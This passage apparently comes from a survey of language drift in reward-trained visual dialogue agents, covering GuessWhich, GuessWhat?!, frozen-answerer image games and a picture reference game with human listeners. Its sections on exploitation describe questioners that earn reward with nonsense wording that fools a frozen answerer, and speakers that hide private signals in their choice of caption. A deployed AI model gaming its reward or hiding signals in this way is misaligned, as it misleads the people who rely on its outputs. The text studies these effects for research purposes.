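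The answers became less evasive. When asked the tennis player's age, the answerer trained by imitation replied that it couldn't see his face, while the one trained with reward put him in his twenties. Das and colleagues suggest that because people's answers vary so much, a network imitating them does fairly well with a safe "I can't tell". Reward discourages such answers because they don't help the questioner find the picture.

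The reward-trained answerer's bolder answers can be false. In a human dialogue about a photograph of a man on a skateboard ramp, the answerer said that he had no helmet and that nobody else was visible. The reward-trained answerer said that he was wearing a helmet and that two other people were in the background. The imitating answerer also made mistakes, calling the man's shirt white and later blue. Das and colleagues do not count true and false answers before and after reward training, so it is unclear from these samples whether the answerer became less accurate or only less cautious.

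Das and colleagues tested whether outsiders could follow the conversations. People read a transcript and picked their five best guesses from 16 photographs. The right picture had an average rank of 3.70 with transcripts from the imitating pair and 2.73 with transcripts from the reward-trained pair. Das and colleagues conclude that the agents "do not deviate off English". The rankings are fairly good evidence against a private code, which should have confused readers who had never trained with the agents. They are weaker evidence that every answer was true, because a reader can find the right picture despite a wrong answer about a detail such as a helmet.

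### GuessWhat?!

In the second game, both players see the same photograph. One player, the oracle, knows which object in it is the target. The other asks questions that the oracle can answer only with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and then guesses the target from a list of the objects. *GuessWhat?!* (De Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016) collected 155,280 games between people, averaging 5.2 questions each. People found the target in 84.6% of all games, and in 91% of those they finished.

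Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, used three networks: a questioner, an oracle that answered, and a guesser that made the final choice. They first trained all three on human games, then froze the oracle and the guesser and trained only the questioner with REINFORCE, using a reward of 1 if the guesser picked the right object and 0 otherwise. Unlike GuessWhich, this setup does not train the listeners jointly with the questioner.

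The table shows scores on new photographs as a percentage of human performance, which Strub and colleagues report as 84.4%. Unlike sampling, beam search looks for the most probable whole question.

| How the questioner picks its words | Trained on human games only | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 45.0 | 62.0 |
| Most probable next word | 46.9 | 57.5 |
| Beam search | 53.0 | 53.2 |

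Reward training helped a great deal when the questioner generated its questions by sampling, but hardly at all when it used beam search.

Later systems scored higher. *Answer-Driven Visual State Estimator for Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue* (2020), a paper on a new questioner and guesser, reports success in 50.94% of new games after supervised training and 71.27% after reward training. *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020) reports 83.32% for new target objects in photographs from the training set and calls this close to the human 84.4%. But abandoned games count as failures in the human figure, and people who finished their games did considerably better.

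Training with reward shortened the questions to an average of 4.0 tokens, compared with 7.1 for the supervised questioner under beam search. With sampling, the questioner's vocabulary on the test photographs shrank from 2,893 words to 1,194. The questioner also learned to stop after 4.1 questions on average, although the reward included no penalty for asking more. Strub and colleagues think this is because additional, noisy questions make the guesser less accurate.

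Some of the shorter questions were no longer grammatical, such as "Is a glove?", "Is in the middle?" and "is it on on far right?". This structural drift happened with both partners frozen, presumably because they could interpret the questions without the missing words. The supervised questioner also had faults. It produced "Is it a ball?" four times in a row, and the unfinished "Is it the one to the right of the girl in?". Strub and colleagues did not count grammatical errors, so the samples show that some reward-trained questions were ungrammatical but not how much more common such questions became.

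### Change of strategy, change of meaning

After reward training, the questioner mostly asked what kind of thing the target was or where it was in the picture. Strub and colleagues note that their oracle should answer these questions best. The oracle network receives the question, the target's category and its bounding-box position, but no pixels. It can work out whether an object is a suitcase on the left, but it has no direct information about whether the suitcase is red. On human questions it was wrong 21.5% of the time. The guesser also represents each object by category and position alone, so even a correct answer about colour would help it little. Asking about colour less often therefore made sense with these partners, and it didn't require any word to change its meaning.

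One round of a dialogue can be written as a product of three probabilities, where $h$ is the conversation so far, $I$ the photograph, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer and $g$ the guess:

$$p(q,a,g\mid h,I)=p(q\mid h)\;p(a\mid q,h,I)\;p(g\mid h,q,a)$$

In GuessWhat?! the questioner and guesser can also use the photograph, but that doesn't affect the argument. A change only in the first factor, the choice of question, is a change of strategy. To detect a change of meaning, a researcher has to hold the question and the photograph fixed. The second factor has changed if the answerer starts saying "yes" to "Are there trees?" for photographs of beaches, and the third has changed if the guesser starts treating that "yes" as a sign of a beach.

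In Strub and colleagues' game, the second and third factors come from frozen networks, so the partners' interpretations can't shift. The questioner can still exploit mistakes they already make, such as by using "glove" for any small object if the oracle accepts it. Counting the topics it asks about would not reveal this. In GuessWhich, all three factors can change together. Das and colleagues describe a shift towards questions that the answerer handles well (the first factor) and towards more detailed answers (the second). They do not report testing whether particular words kept their meanings.

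A single network can both write the questions and make the guess. *Overprotective Training Environments Fall Short at Testing Time* (2021) describes a questioner, built by Shekhar and colleagues in 2019, that uses one internal summary of the photograph and the conversation for both jobs. The version described there learned only from human games. If researchers trained such a network on reward, its questions and how it interprets the answers could shift together, leaving only the oracle as an outside check on what the questions mean.

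### No reference text

BLEU compares text with human references, which exist for the relay but not for a free dialogue. Whether a fourth question is good depends on the first three questions and their answers, and no person has had that exact conversation. Strub and colleagues point out that their game reward, by contrast, does not depend on human dialogue.

Comparing the agents with a human conversation about the same picture does not solve the problem. The person asking about the skiers began with "What are their genders?" and the reward-trained questioner with "Are people male or female or both?". These questions ask for the same information but share only the word "are", so BLEU would be zero. "Is he wearing glasses?" and "Is he wearing hat?" ask about different things but share three of their four words. Overlap is even less useful for the short answers, since "yes" and "no" are both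 normal replies and only the photograph determines which is right.

Researchers can also test the answerer on human conversations, which include a human answer for comparison. Das and colleagues gave their answerer the human questions and had it rank 100 possible answers by probability. Reward training hardly changed the average position of the human answer, from 21.83 to 21.54. The average of one divided by the position, which gives more weight to the top places, fell slightly, from 0.436 to 0.428. Like RealNLL in the relay, this test measures how well the agent predicts what people write, not what it writes itself.

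No automatic measure of dialogue agrees well with human judgment, so De Vries and colleagues regard task success as a promising alternative. Task success is reasonable for comparing systems, but it can't also serve as a check on drift, because the agents are trained to maximize it.

### How little the conversation adds

Success in GuessWhich may not depend much on the conversation. In *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the supervised agents of Das and colleagues and replaced one source of information at a time with noise. They scored the questioner on 40,000 photographs, where random guessing would give a percentile rank of 50.

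| What they replaced with noise in every round | Percentile rank after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.6 |
| The photograph the answerer sees | 92.2 |
| The answers | 91.7 |
| The questions | 89.6 |
| The caption | 52.5 |

Replacing the answers with random words lowered the questioner's score by less than one point. With a random caption, the questioner started at chance and gained only 2.5 points over ten rounds. Even without noise, its score was slightly lower after the tenth round than after the first. Scrambling the questions lowered the score more than scrambling the answers did, which is odd because only the answers can add new information about the photograph.

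Mironenco and colleagues also swapped every "yes" and "no", which changed the score by less than 0.3 points. In one conversation, about a photograph of a man and a child on a snowy slope, the questioner asked ten times whether the man was wearing a hat. When the researchers replaced the photograph with noise, the answers switched from "yes" to "no", but the rank of the right picture barely changed.

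These results weaken GuessWhich as a test of meaning. If the questioner pays so little attention to "yes" and "no", an answerer could use them wrongly and lose almost no reward, so a high score would be weak evidence that the answers were true. The study did not include reward-trained agents, which may use the conversation more. Consistent with this, Das and colleagues' reward-trained pair kept its accuracy in later rounds while the supervised pair lost some. But the caption could still account for most of the reward-trained pair's score.

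### A person asks the questions

In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (2017), Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues replaced the questioner with people recruited online. Each person saw a machine-written caption and a pool of similar photographs, asked the answerer nine questions, and clicked on photographs until they found the right one. They played 560 games across ten pools, some with the supervised answerer and the rest with the reward-trained one.

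People needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the supervised answerer and 7.19 with the reward-trained one, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p=0.44$). They also rated the two answerers about equally on six qualities, including accuracy, fluency and detail. The similar ratings for detail are surprising, because Das and colleagues had found the reward-trained answers much more informative.

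Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress between bots does not seem to predict progress with people, but their comparison with network questioners on the same pools suggests a narrower conclusion. The table shows the average number of guesses, so lower is better.

| Questioner | Supervised answerer | Reward-trained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Supervised network | 5.6 | 5.3 |
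| Reward-trained network | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Changing the answerer made little difference for any questioner. Nearly all of the improvement in games between bots came from the reward-trained questioner, which the human study left out. People therefore had little improvement to benefit from, and their results are not evidence that the answerer's language had drifted. Testing whether the questioner's gains carry over to games with people would require people to answer its questions, an experiment that Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest for future work.

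The bottom row also works as a test for a private code. The reward-trained questioner did as well with the supervised answerer, which had only imitated people, as with the answerer it had trained with. If the trained pair had given words new meanings, the questioner should have done worse with the supervised answerer. This is encouraging, but Mironenco and colleagues' results limit what it can prove, because a questioner that relies mainly on the caption would do equally well with almost any partner.

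The networks beat the people in every pairing, but the choice of pictures may have helped them. The researchers chose target photographs whose features were close to the average for a category, then filled each pool with pictures from the region around the target. A network trained to minimise squared distance tends to predict an average when it is unsure, so its estimate could land near the target even if it had learned little from the conversation.

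### One partner or several

Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, found much worse language in the same game. They used the reward and the gradual switch from Das and colleagues with their own network designs, and the English of their single pair of agents became incoherent. One question was "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", and the answer was "you couldn't be late teens, his". Agarwal and colleagues think the agents were trying to fit several questions or answers into one message.

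The researchers compared this pair with two groups, one with a single questioner and three answerers, the other with three questioners and a single answerer. For each batch of photographs, the program picked one of the three agents at random. The researchers then asked 61 people to rank the four systems' conversations about 102 photographs from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Some people judged the questions from the caption alone, and others judged the answers while looking at the photograph.

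| Average rank | Supervised | One pair | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Coherence, judged by question raters | 2.08 | 3.73 | 2.34 | 1.83 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |
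| Coherence, judged by answer raters | 2.09 | 3.64 | 2.35 | 1.90 |

The single pair came last by a wide margin on every measure, and the other three systems scored close together. All three reward-trained systems had the same task reward, so reward alone can't explain the gap. The difference came from the partners, because a phrase that only one partner understands is less useful to an agent that also has to talk to two others.

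When three answerers share the work, each gets about a third of the reward updates and has less opportunity to drift, which is a simpler explanation for part of the result. But the one questioner in that group trained as much as the questioner in the single pair, and its grammar still ranked better, at 2.24 against 3.67. The one answerer that served three questioners also trained as much as the answerer in the single pair, and it ranked 1.98 against 3.75. Less training of their own cannot explain these two agents' rankings, although their partners had changed less and may have kept them closer to English.

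Rankings show the order of the systems but not the distance between them, so a rank of 3.7 could mean slightly awkward English or gibberish. Relevance and grammar also fell together, perhaps because people find it hard to call a garbled answer relevant. A relevant answer can still be false, so an answerer that described a nonexistent helmet could rank well for grammar and perhaps for relevance.

The answer-ranking results only partly match the human judgments. The mean reciprocal rank of the human answer fell from 0.610 for the supervised answerer to 0.459 for the single pair, and recovered to about 0.6 in both groups. But the human answer ranked in the answerer's top ten between 72.3% and 72.7% of the time in all four systems. This measure alone would not have revealed the collapse that the human judges noticed.

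Agarwal and colleagues write that Das and colleagues had also seen their agents quickly diverge from natural language. But the earlier paper reports the opposite for its trained pair, and people who read that pair's conversations found them easier to use. As with the relay, the same game and reward led to very different amounts of drift. The two studies used different network designs and versions of VisDial, but nobody has isolated the cause. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't ask people to guess the picture from the garbled conversations, so it is unclear how much a human reader could still have learned from them.

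## Image guessing with a fixed answerer

In GuessWhich, both agents learn, so either could cause a change in their English. In *Dialog without Dialog Data*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained only the questioner in a similar game and kept the answerer frozen. With ordinary training, the questions still degenerated into strings such as "sweetest meters what is the color?".

### The game

The questioner sees a pool of two, four or nine photographs, one of which is the secret target, and asks one, five or nine questions. The answerer looks at the target and replies to each question without seeing earlier questions, and the questioner guesses after every reply. Cogswell and colleagues left out the caption that GuessWhich provides because Mironenco and colleagues had shown that conversation adds little to it. The questioner therefore learns about the target only from the replies. It is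 trained on the probability it gives to the target, which does not depend on the wording of the questions.

The answerer is a standard network for answering questions about images, trained on VQAv2, a collection of questions and answers that people wrote about photographs. Since the questioner might ask about a surfer who appears only in another picture of the pool, the researchers added the reply "Not Relevant". To teach it, they gave every training photograph one extra question, drawn at random, with "Not Relevant" as the correct answer. These extra questions were all ordinary ones written by people, so the answerer was not trained to reject garbled English.

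The questioner also started with VQAv2 and was never trained on human dialogue. For each question, VQAv2 has at least one pair of similar photographs with different answers, such as two photographs of birds for "What is in the bird's beak?". Each pair works as a one-round game, in which the questioner learned to write the human question from the two photographs and to pick the correct photograph from the human answer.

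### Three questioners

Cogswell and colleagues compared three versions of the questioner. The first had no further training after this stage. The second had ordinary fine-tuning, in which the whole network, including the part that writes sentences, kept training on the guessing game.

The third, protected version separates what to ask from how to word it. A planner encodes the topic of the next question as 128 variables with four possible values each, and a sentence module turns this code into words. During the first stage, the network maximises

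$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim e}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\frac{1}{128}\sum_{n=1}^{128}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(e(z_n\mid x,\mathcal I)\,\|\,\mathcal U\big)$$

where $x$ is the human question, $\mathcal I$ the pool, $z$ the code, $e$ an encoder that produces the code from the question, and $\mathcal U$ the distribution that makes all four values equally likely. The first term rewards codes from which the sentence module can recover the question. The second charges for information. A variable costs nothing if the encoder picks its value at random and $\log 4$, about 1.39, if the question fully determines it.

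The researchers then froze the sentence module. They trained only the parts that track the conversation and guess the image for 20 passes through the data, then trained the planner along with them for five more.

### Four automatic measures

Accuracy is the share of games in which the final guess is right. Perplexity comes from a language model trained on VQAv2 questions. Relevance depends on the frozen answerer, whose probabilities are written $p_A$ here. For a question $q$ and the photographs $i$ in the pool, it is

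$$\max_{i}\big[1-p_A(\text{Not Relevant}\mid i,q)\big]$$

Diversity is the percentage of all n-grams in the questions that are distinct. The paper prints this ratio inverted, but only this definition fits its numbers. The measures gave conflicting results with nine photographs and nine rounds, where random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.11.

| Questioner | Accuracy | Perplexity | Relevance | Diversity (%) |
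|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.18 | 2.72 | 0.77 | 1.11 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.78 | 40.66 | 0.77 | 2.57 |
| Protected | 0.53 | 2.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The questioner trained with ordinary fine-tuning had the highest accuracy, by 25 points, but its perplexity was 16 times that of the protected questioner. Relevance was nearly the same for all three questioners, so this metric did not detect that one of them was producing gibberish.

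The relevance score has two weaknesses here. It comes from the same answerer network that the questioner trained with, which learned to reject misplaced questions but not senseless ones. It also uses only the best match in the pool, so larger pools tend to score higher. If the answerer wrongly accepted a senseless question for one photograph in ten, independently each time, it would accept the question for at least one photograph in 19% of pools of two and 61% of pools of nine. The ordinary questioner's relevance did rise, from 0.62 with two random photographs to 0.77 with nine, while the protected questioner's stayed about the same.

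The gibberish scored higher on diversity because a questioner that strings words together at random rarely repeats a sequence. Cogswell and colleagues interpret the high score as another sign of drift, although researchers often consider diversity a strength because text generators tend to repeat a few safe sentences.

Ordinary fine-tuning had the best accuracy in only one of the six settings, the nine-photograph game. "Contrasting" pairs are similar photographs with different answers to the same human question, as in the first stage of training.

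| Pool and number of rounds | Accuracy, no fine-tuning | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, protected | Perplexity, ordinary | Relevance, ordinary | Relevance, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 contrasting, 1 round | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 10.62 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 2 contrasting, 5 rounds | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 10.62 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 2 random, 5 rounds | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 16.95 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
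| 9 random, 9 rounds | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 40.66 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 9 animals, 9 rounds | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 12.56 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 9 birds, 9 rounds | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 20.92 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

On images of animals and birds, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the questioner's English and raised accuracy by only one or two points. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020) found this surprising, because a questioner that is free to drift should at least be good at earning its reward. Perhaps the questioner had learned quirks of the answerer that worked on everyday photographs but not on close-ups of birds.

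The language scores for one and five rounds with contrasting pairs are identical for all three questioners, so they probably come from a single calculation. Cogswell and colleagues write that animals and birds make the game harder. That holds for the ordinary questioner, but the protected one was more accurate with animals and birds (0.74) than with everyday photographs (0.53).

A perfect relevance score doesn't guarantee useful questions either. For one pool of birds, the protected questioner asked "what kind of bird is in the image?" and then "what kind of bird is this?", and got the reply "crow" both times. Both questions are relevant to any photograph of a bird. The questioner without fine-tuning also had a relevance of 1.00 on birds, but it guessed right half as often as the protected one.

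### People as judges and answerers

For the human judgments, the researchers took 300 random pools of four photographs in which all three questioners had guessed correctly after five rounds. They picked one round from each pool and showed people two systems' questions side by side. People chose the more relevant question when they could see the photographs, and the more understandable one when they couldn't. The table gives percentages from Cogswell and colleagues.

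| Comparison | More relevant | Equally relevant | More understandable | Equally understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected against ordinary | 47.8 to 30.2 | 22.0 | 49.4 to 17.9 | 32.7 |
| No fine-tuning against ordinary | 48.8 to 31.7 | 19.6 | 48.1 to 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Protected against no fine-tuning | 36.6 to 38.4 | 25.0 | 24.8 to 26.2 | 49.0 |

People clearly preferred the undrifted questions, and the preference was stronger for clarity than for relevance. But they saw only pools that every system had solved, which were probably easier than average.

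In a second test, people replaced the answerer, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues had suggested. Each person looked at the target and answered four questions in real time, and then the questioner guessed. The protected questioner guessed correctly in 69% of games, the ordinary one in 45% and the one without fine-tuning in 23%.

Cogswell and colleagues don't report how many games people played. Their percentages (69.39, 44.90 and 22.92) match 34 of 49, 22 of 49 and 11 of 48, so there may have been only about 50 games per system. If so, the gap between 69% and 45% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 19 points. That many games would be enough to show with fair confidence that the protected questioner did better, but not by how much.

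If these pools also had four photographs, the questioner without fine-tuning did no better than chance, although people found its English as clear as the protected questioner's. The questioner without fine-tuning had never learned to combine several answers, and its accuracy fell after the first round even with the network answerer. Poor accuracy with people can therefore have causes other than poor language.

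The ordinary questioner's 45% with people is different, because it had done well with the frozen network. It scored 86% with two random photographs and 78% with nine, which suggests about 80% with four. The protected questioner's 69% with people is between its network scores of 95% and 53% in the same two settings. The comparison is rough because the numbers of rounds differ, but it suggests that much of what the ordinary questioner had learned worked only with the network.

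### How a frozen answerer can reward nonsense

Suppose a pool has $P$ equally likely photographs, and the answerer always gives the same reply to the same question about the same photograph. If a question would get $k$ different replies across the pool, the photographs fall into $k$ groups, and the questioner can do no better than name one photograph from the group that fits the reply. Its chance of being right after that question is

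$$\frac{k}{P}$$

After asking one yes-or-no question about nine photographs, the questioner has at most a 2/9 chance of guessing the right one. This limit depends on the number of different replies, not on whether they are true. The questioner therefore gains from any wording that makes the answerer respond differently to different photographs, even if the replies differ only because one is wrong.

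If two photographs both show red buses, the question "What color is the bus?" gets the answer "red" for both and doesn't help the questioner tell them apart. But if adding some odd word to the question makes the network answer "white" for one of them, perhaps because of a pale sky, the questioner can tell them apart every time. A person would ignore the odd word and answer "red" for both, so the questioner would have to guess.

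Networks of this kind can give the same answer even after a question's words are deleted or replaced. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, tested an earlier image-answering network that was right 61.1% of the time. It kept more than half of that accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. When they replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet" or "childhood", 75.6% of the network's originally correct answers stayed the same. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, cut "What color is the flower?" down to "flower?". The same type of network still answered "yellow", and its confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. People's accuracy fell from 76% to 41% when they were given questions shortened in this way.

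A questioner facing such a network loses little by dropping grammar or even content words. It may also benefit from adding nonsense, which can change the network's answers. Mudrakarta and colleagues found that putting "in not a lot of words" before each question cut the network's accuracy to 35.5%, even though the phrase doesn't change what is being asked.

In one sample game, three of the ordinary questioner's five questions put stray words in front of a more or less normal question: "sweetest meters what is the color?", "diving what day is the cabinet?" and "equestrian pads what can be seen?". The answerer replied "oval" to the question about the cabinet. The stray words may have influenced the replies, but Cogswell and colleagues did not test this by removing them and asking again. They do note that the answerer's replies can be informative without being intelligible, which allows the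 questioner's language to drift.

### Drift with one learner

*Dialog without Dialog Data* shows that language can drift even when only one agent learns. In the 2017 negotiation experiments, Lewis and colleagues had frozen one partner to prevent drift. Here the questioner can exploit the frozen answerer's mistakes, and it also keeps learning how to interpret the answers. It can learn, for example, that "oval" in reply to a certain senseless question means the second photograph. The parts of the questioner that ask questions and interpret answers can therefore adapt to each other. In GuessWhat?!, Strub and colleagues froze the guesser as well as the oracle, and the sample questions lost some grammar but remained understandable. The frozen guesser may explain the milder drift, but the games differ in too many ways to be sure. Cogswell and colleagues did not test their own game with the guessing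 part frozen, or with an answerer that learns, so their results don't show how much a second learner would add to the drift.

They did test which safeguards mattered, averaging results over pool sizes and types of photograph. Freezing the sentence module was not enough to prevent drift. When the planner sent it unrestricted vectors instead of codes and the first stage had no penalty on information, perplexity was 4.27 and diversity 4.33%, compared with 2.57 and 0.86% for the full system. Restoring the penalty while keeping the vectors lowered perplexity to 2.45. A frozen module can evidently still produce strange sentences if the planner learns to send it inputs unlike those it was trained on, a risk that one of the NeurIPS reviewers had raised.

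Unfreezing the sentence module while keeping the code and the penalty improved perplexity slightly, to 2.54, but the researchers found the questions somewhat less understandable when they read them. The comparison also has no run that mixes the game with continued imitation of human questions, which the same reviewer called standard practice, so it can't show whether that simpler method would have kept the ordinary questioner's English intact.

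How far a single learner drifts depends partly on how easily it can exploit its partner. Speakers that Lazaridou and colleagues trained with a fixed listener did only 1 to 12 points worse with people than with that listener. Drift can also occur without a partner. Sullivan and Koller found it in two of three language models trained alone on reward for correct answers.

Recent work on image questioners treats exploitation as a known risk. *RISE* (2026) trains a questioner alongside an answering network and checks that each question is well formed and answerable from the image, so that the questioner can't earn reward just by confusing the answerer. The answering network performs this check itself, which avoids training a separate judge. However, a garbled question could pass if the network wrongly judges it sensible, as could also happen with the relevance score of 2020.

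## A picture reference game with human listeners

When a person plays an image-guessing dialogue with a trained agent, a poor result can come from the agent's choice of questions, its grammar, its mistakes, or some combination of these. Lazaridou and colleagues used a simpler game, in which the speaker sends a single message about one of two pictures. They gave the same messages to the listener that had trained with the speaker, to a network that had not, and to people. They also ran a version that isolates pragmatic drift by limiting the speaker to human-written captions.

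### Two pictures and three listeners

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a set of about 10,000 clip-art scenes featuring two children, Mike and Jenny. Each scene has about six captions written by people. *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016), which describes an earlier game with these scenes, mentions misspellings and grammatical errors in the captions.

Both players see a target picture and a distractor picture, but only the speaker knows which is which. The reward is 1 if the listener picks the target and −1 otherwise. The test data contain 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 hard pairs. The pictures in the hard pairs are more alike.

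They first checked how well people can play the game with these captions, in 50 rounds per condition. On hard pairs, a human listener was right 81% of the time when the human speaker picked a caption without seeing the distractor, and 97% when the speaker could see it. So the captions allow nearly perfect play, but only if the speaker takes the distractor into account.

Each artificial speaker trained with its own joint listener. The fixed listener had trained beforehand on human captions that share few words with the distractor's captions, and it then stayed frozen. People gave 400 judgments per speaker, all on hard pairs. The researchers mixed messages from several similar speakers in each session to keep people from learning one speaker's habits, so the sessions tested whether the messages worked as ordinary English. People judged the reward-tuned speakers and the plain captioner in different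 sessions, so a small difference between them may come from the sessions.

### Ten speakers

One speaker started with no English and learned from reward alone to send strings of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100. All the others started from a captioner, a network trained to describe a single picture without seeing the distractor. The researchers tested the captioner unchanged, in two versions that pick words differently, and then adapted it to the game in three ways.

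Reward tuning continued training the captioner on the game with REINFORCE, with or without a KL penalty for moving away from its original word probabilities. Multi-task training combined the game with further training on human captions, weighted either a tenth as much as the game or equally. The third method froze the captioner and trained only a small module, called a reranker, to choose one of 20 sentences the captioner generated.

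The direct reranker (a "product of experts" in the paper) learns which sentences earn reward for a given pair of pictures, and one version also considers how probable the captioner finds each sentence. The noisy-channel reranker instead contains its own model of a listener and scores each candidate $m$ as

$$p(\text{target}\mid m,\ \text{both pictures})\times p(m\mid\text{target})$$

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target, and the second is the probability the captioner gives the sentence. Suppose the captioner gives "the girl has a dog" a probability of 0.6 and "the girl is holding a kite" 0.4, and the speaker estimates that a listener would pick the target half the time after the dog sentence and 95% of the time after the kite sentence. The scores are 0.30 and 0.38, so the kite sentence ranks higher even though the captioner gives it a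 lower probability.

### Good partners, poor English speakers

On easy pairs, every joint listener was right at least 91% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on hard pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 98 | – | 50 |
| Captioner, most probable next word | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Captioner, most probable of 20 samples | 78 | 77 | 77 |
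| Reward-tuned | 82 | 63 | 62 |
| Reward-tuned, KL penalty | 79 | 77 | 69 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | 94 | 71 | 71 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 1 | 90 | 69 | 69 |
| Direct reranker | 92 | 81 | 81 |
| Direct reranker with captioner's probability | 91 | 83 | 78 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83 | 84 | 86 |

The invented code scored highest with its partner but was useless to people. Among the nine speakers that started from English, success with people had almost no correlation with success with the joint listener (about 0.02), but a strong one with success with the fixed listener (about 0.86). Lazaridou and colleagues likewise found that the fixed listener's success significantly predicted people's, and they call it "somewhat alarming" that the joint listener's did not. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (2023) cites their result as a reason to test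 captions on people as well as on a network.

All four speakers whose captioner kept learning during the game did worse with people than the unchanged captioner did, by 6 to 16 points. The reward had improved their performance with their own listeners but worsened it with everyone else. The KL penalty recovered 7 of the 16 points lost to reward tuning. Giving the human captions more weight in multi-task training recovered none.

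The rerankers did better because they could only choose among the captioner's sentences, not change them. The direct reranker still scored 9 points higher than the noisy-channel one with its own listener, but 5 points lower with people. With 400 judgments each, the 95% margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 5 points, so it is uncertain which of the two did better with people. Only the noisy-channel reranker beat the captioner with people by a statistically significant amount. This may be because its listener model compares the sentence with each picture separately, much as a human reader would, while the direct reranker merges the pictures before scoring and may more easily learn arbitrary links between picture pairs and sentences.

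### What the language scores missed

The researchers also computed the structural score $\log p(m)$, the semantic score $\log p(m\mid i)$, and the overlap of single words and of three-word sequences with human captions of the target. A lower value on any of these four measures indicates more drift.

| Speaker | Structural score | Semantic score | Word overlap | Three-word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
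| Captioner, most probable next word | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Captioner, most probable of 20 samples | −8.71 | −7.77 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Reward-tuned | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Reward-tuned, KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Direct reranker | −10.18 | −8.79 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
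| Direct reranker with captioner's probability | −8.95 | −7.94 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | −10.02 | −8.59 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

For a scene with a tent, the reward-tuned speaker without a KL penalty wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Its messages had an average structural score of −442. A language model that gave each of the captioner's 2,685 words the same probability would score a message of the maximum 25 words at about −197. The trained language model therefore gave these messages a far lower probability than the uniform one would. People still picked the right picture 62% of the time, clearly above chance, presumably because a word such as "camping" gives a clue to the scene. The semantic score also fell sharply, to −280, since bad grammar lowers it too.

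A false but fluent message had little effect on the scores. For the same scene, the direct reranker chose "the tent is in the tree", one of the cases in which it used "tree" for the ground. Yet its average semantic score was only about 1 point below the captioner's. If one message in ten contained a swap that lowered its score by 4 points, the average would fall by only 0.4. The rerankers also have an advantage on this measure, as Lazaridou and colleagues point out, because all their sentences come from a captioner that had learned to produce sentences that score well on it. The captioner was frozen, so the reward cannot have changed how it used "tree", and the false sentence must have been among those it proposed.

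To find out which scores predict understanding, the researchers compared the scores of messages that people got right with those of messages they got wrong, separately for each speaker. Word overlap differed significantly for six of the nine speakers, three-word overlap for five, the structural score for three and the semantic score for none. With 36 tests at the 0.5% level, chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result on average, so the pattern for word overlap is unlikely to be an accident.

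Word overlap, however, is a poor way to compare speakers. The multi-task speaker with the lower caption weight had a word overlap score of 0.78, higher than one version of the captioner, but it did worse with human listeners. It wrote sentences such as "mike is jenny on the the tent", in which most of the words were right but the relation between them made no sense.

None of the four scores predicted which of the noisy-channel reranker's messages would lead people to choose the wrong picture. All four are calculated without the distractor, so they can't show when a message fits both pictures. Such messages are a likely source of the remaining errors once a speaker's grammar and word meanings are mostly intact.

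### Choosing among true sentences

A speaker limited to human captions of the target still chooses which caption to send, and that choice can carry a private signal. Suppose both pictures show Mike in a hat and Jenny sitting down. If the speaker mentions the hat whenever the target is the darker picture, and Jenny whenever it is the lighter one, a joint listener can learn the rule and win every game. The words keep their ordinary meanings, but a person finds either sentence true of both pictures and so wins only half the time.

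Lazaridou and colleagues tested for such signals with the direct reranker, which now chose among up to five human captions. The joint listener learned to read the messages in every condition. The speaker and the listener each had a network that turned pictures into numbers, and the conditions differed in whether these networks could also change during the game.

| What could change, besides the way the listener reads text | Joint listener (%) | People (%) | Difference (points) |
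|---|---|---|---|
| The module that chooses the caption | 88 | 92 | −4 |
| That module and the speaker's image network | 92 | 90 | +2 |
| That module and both image networks | 96 | 88 | +8 |

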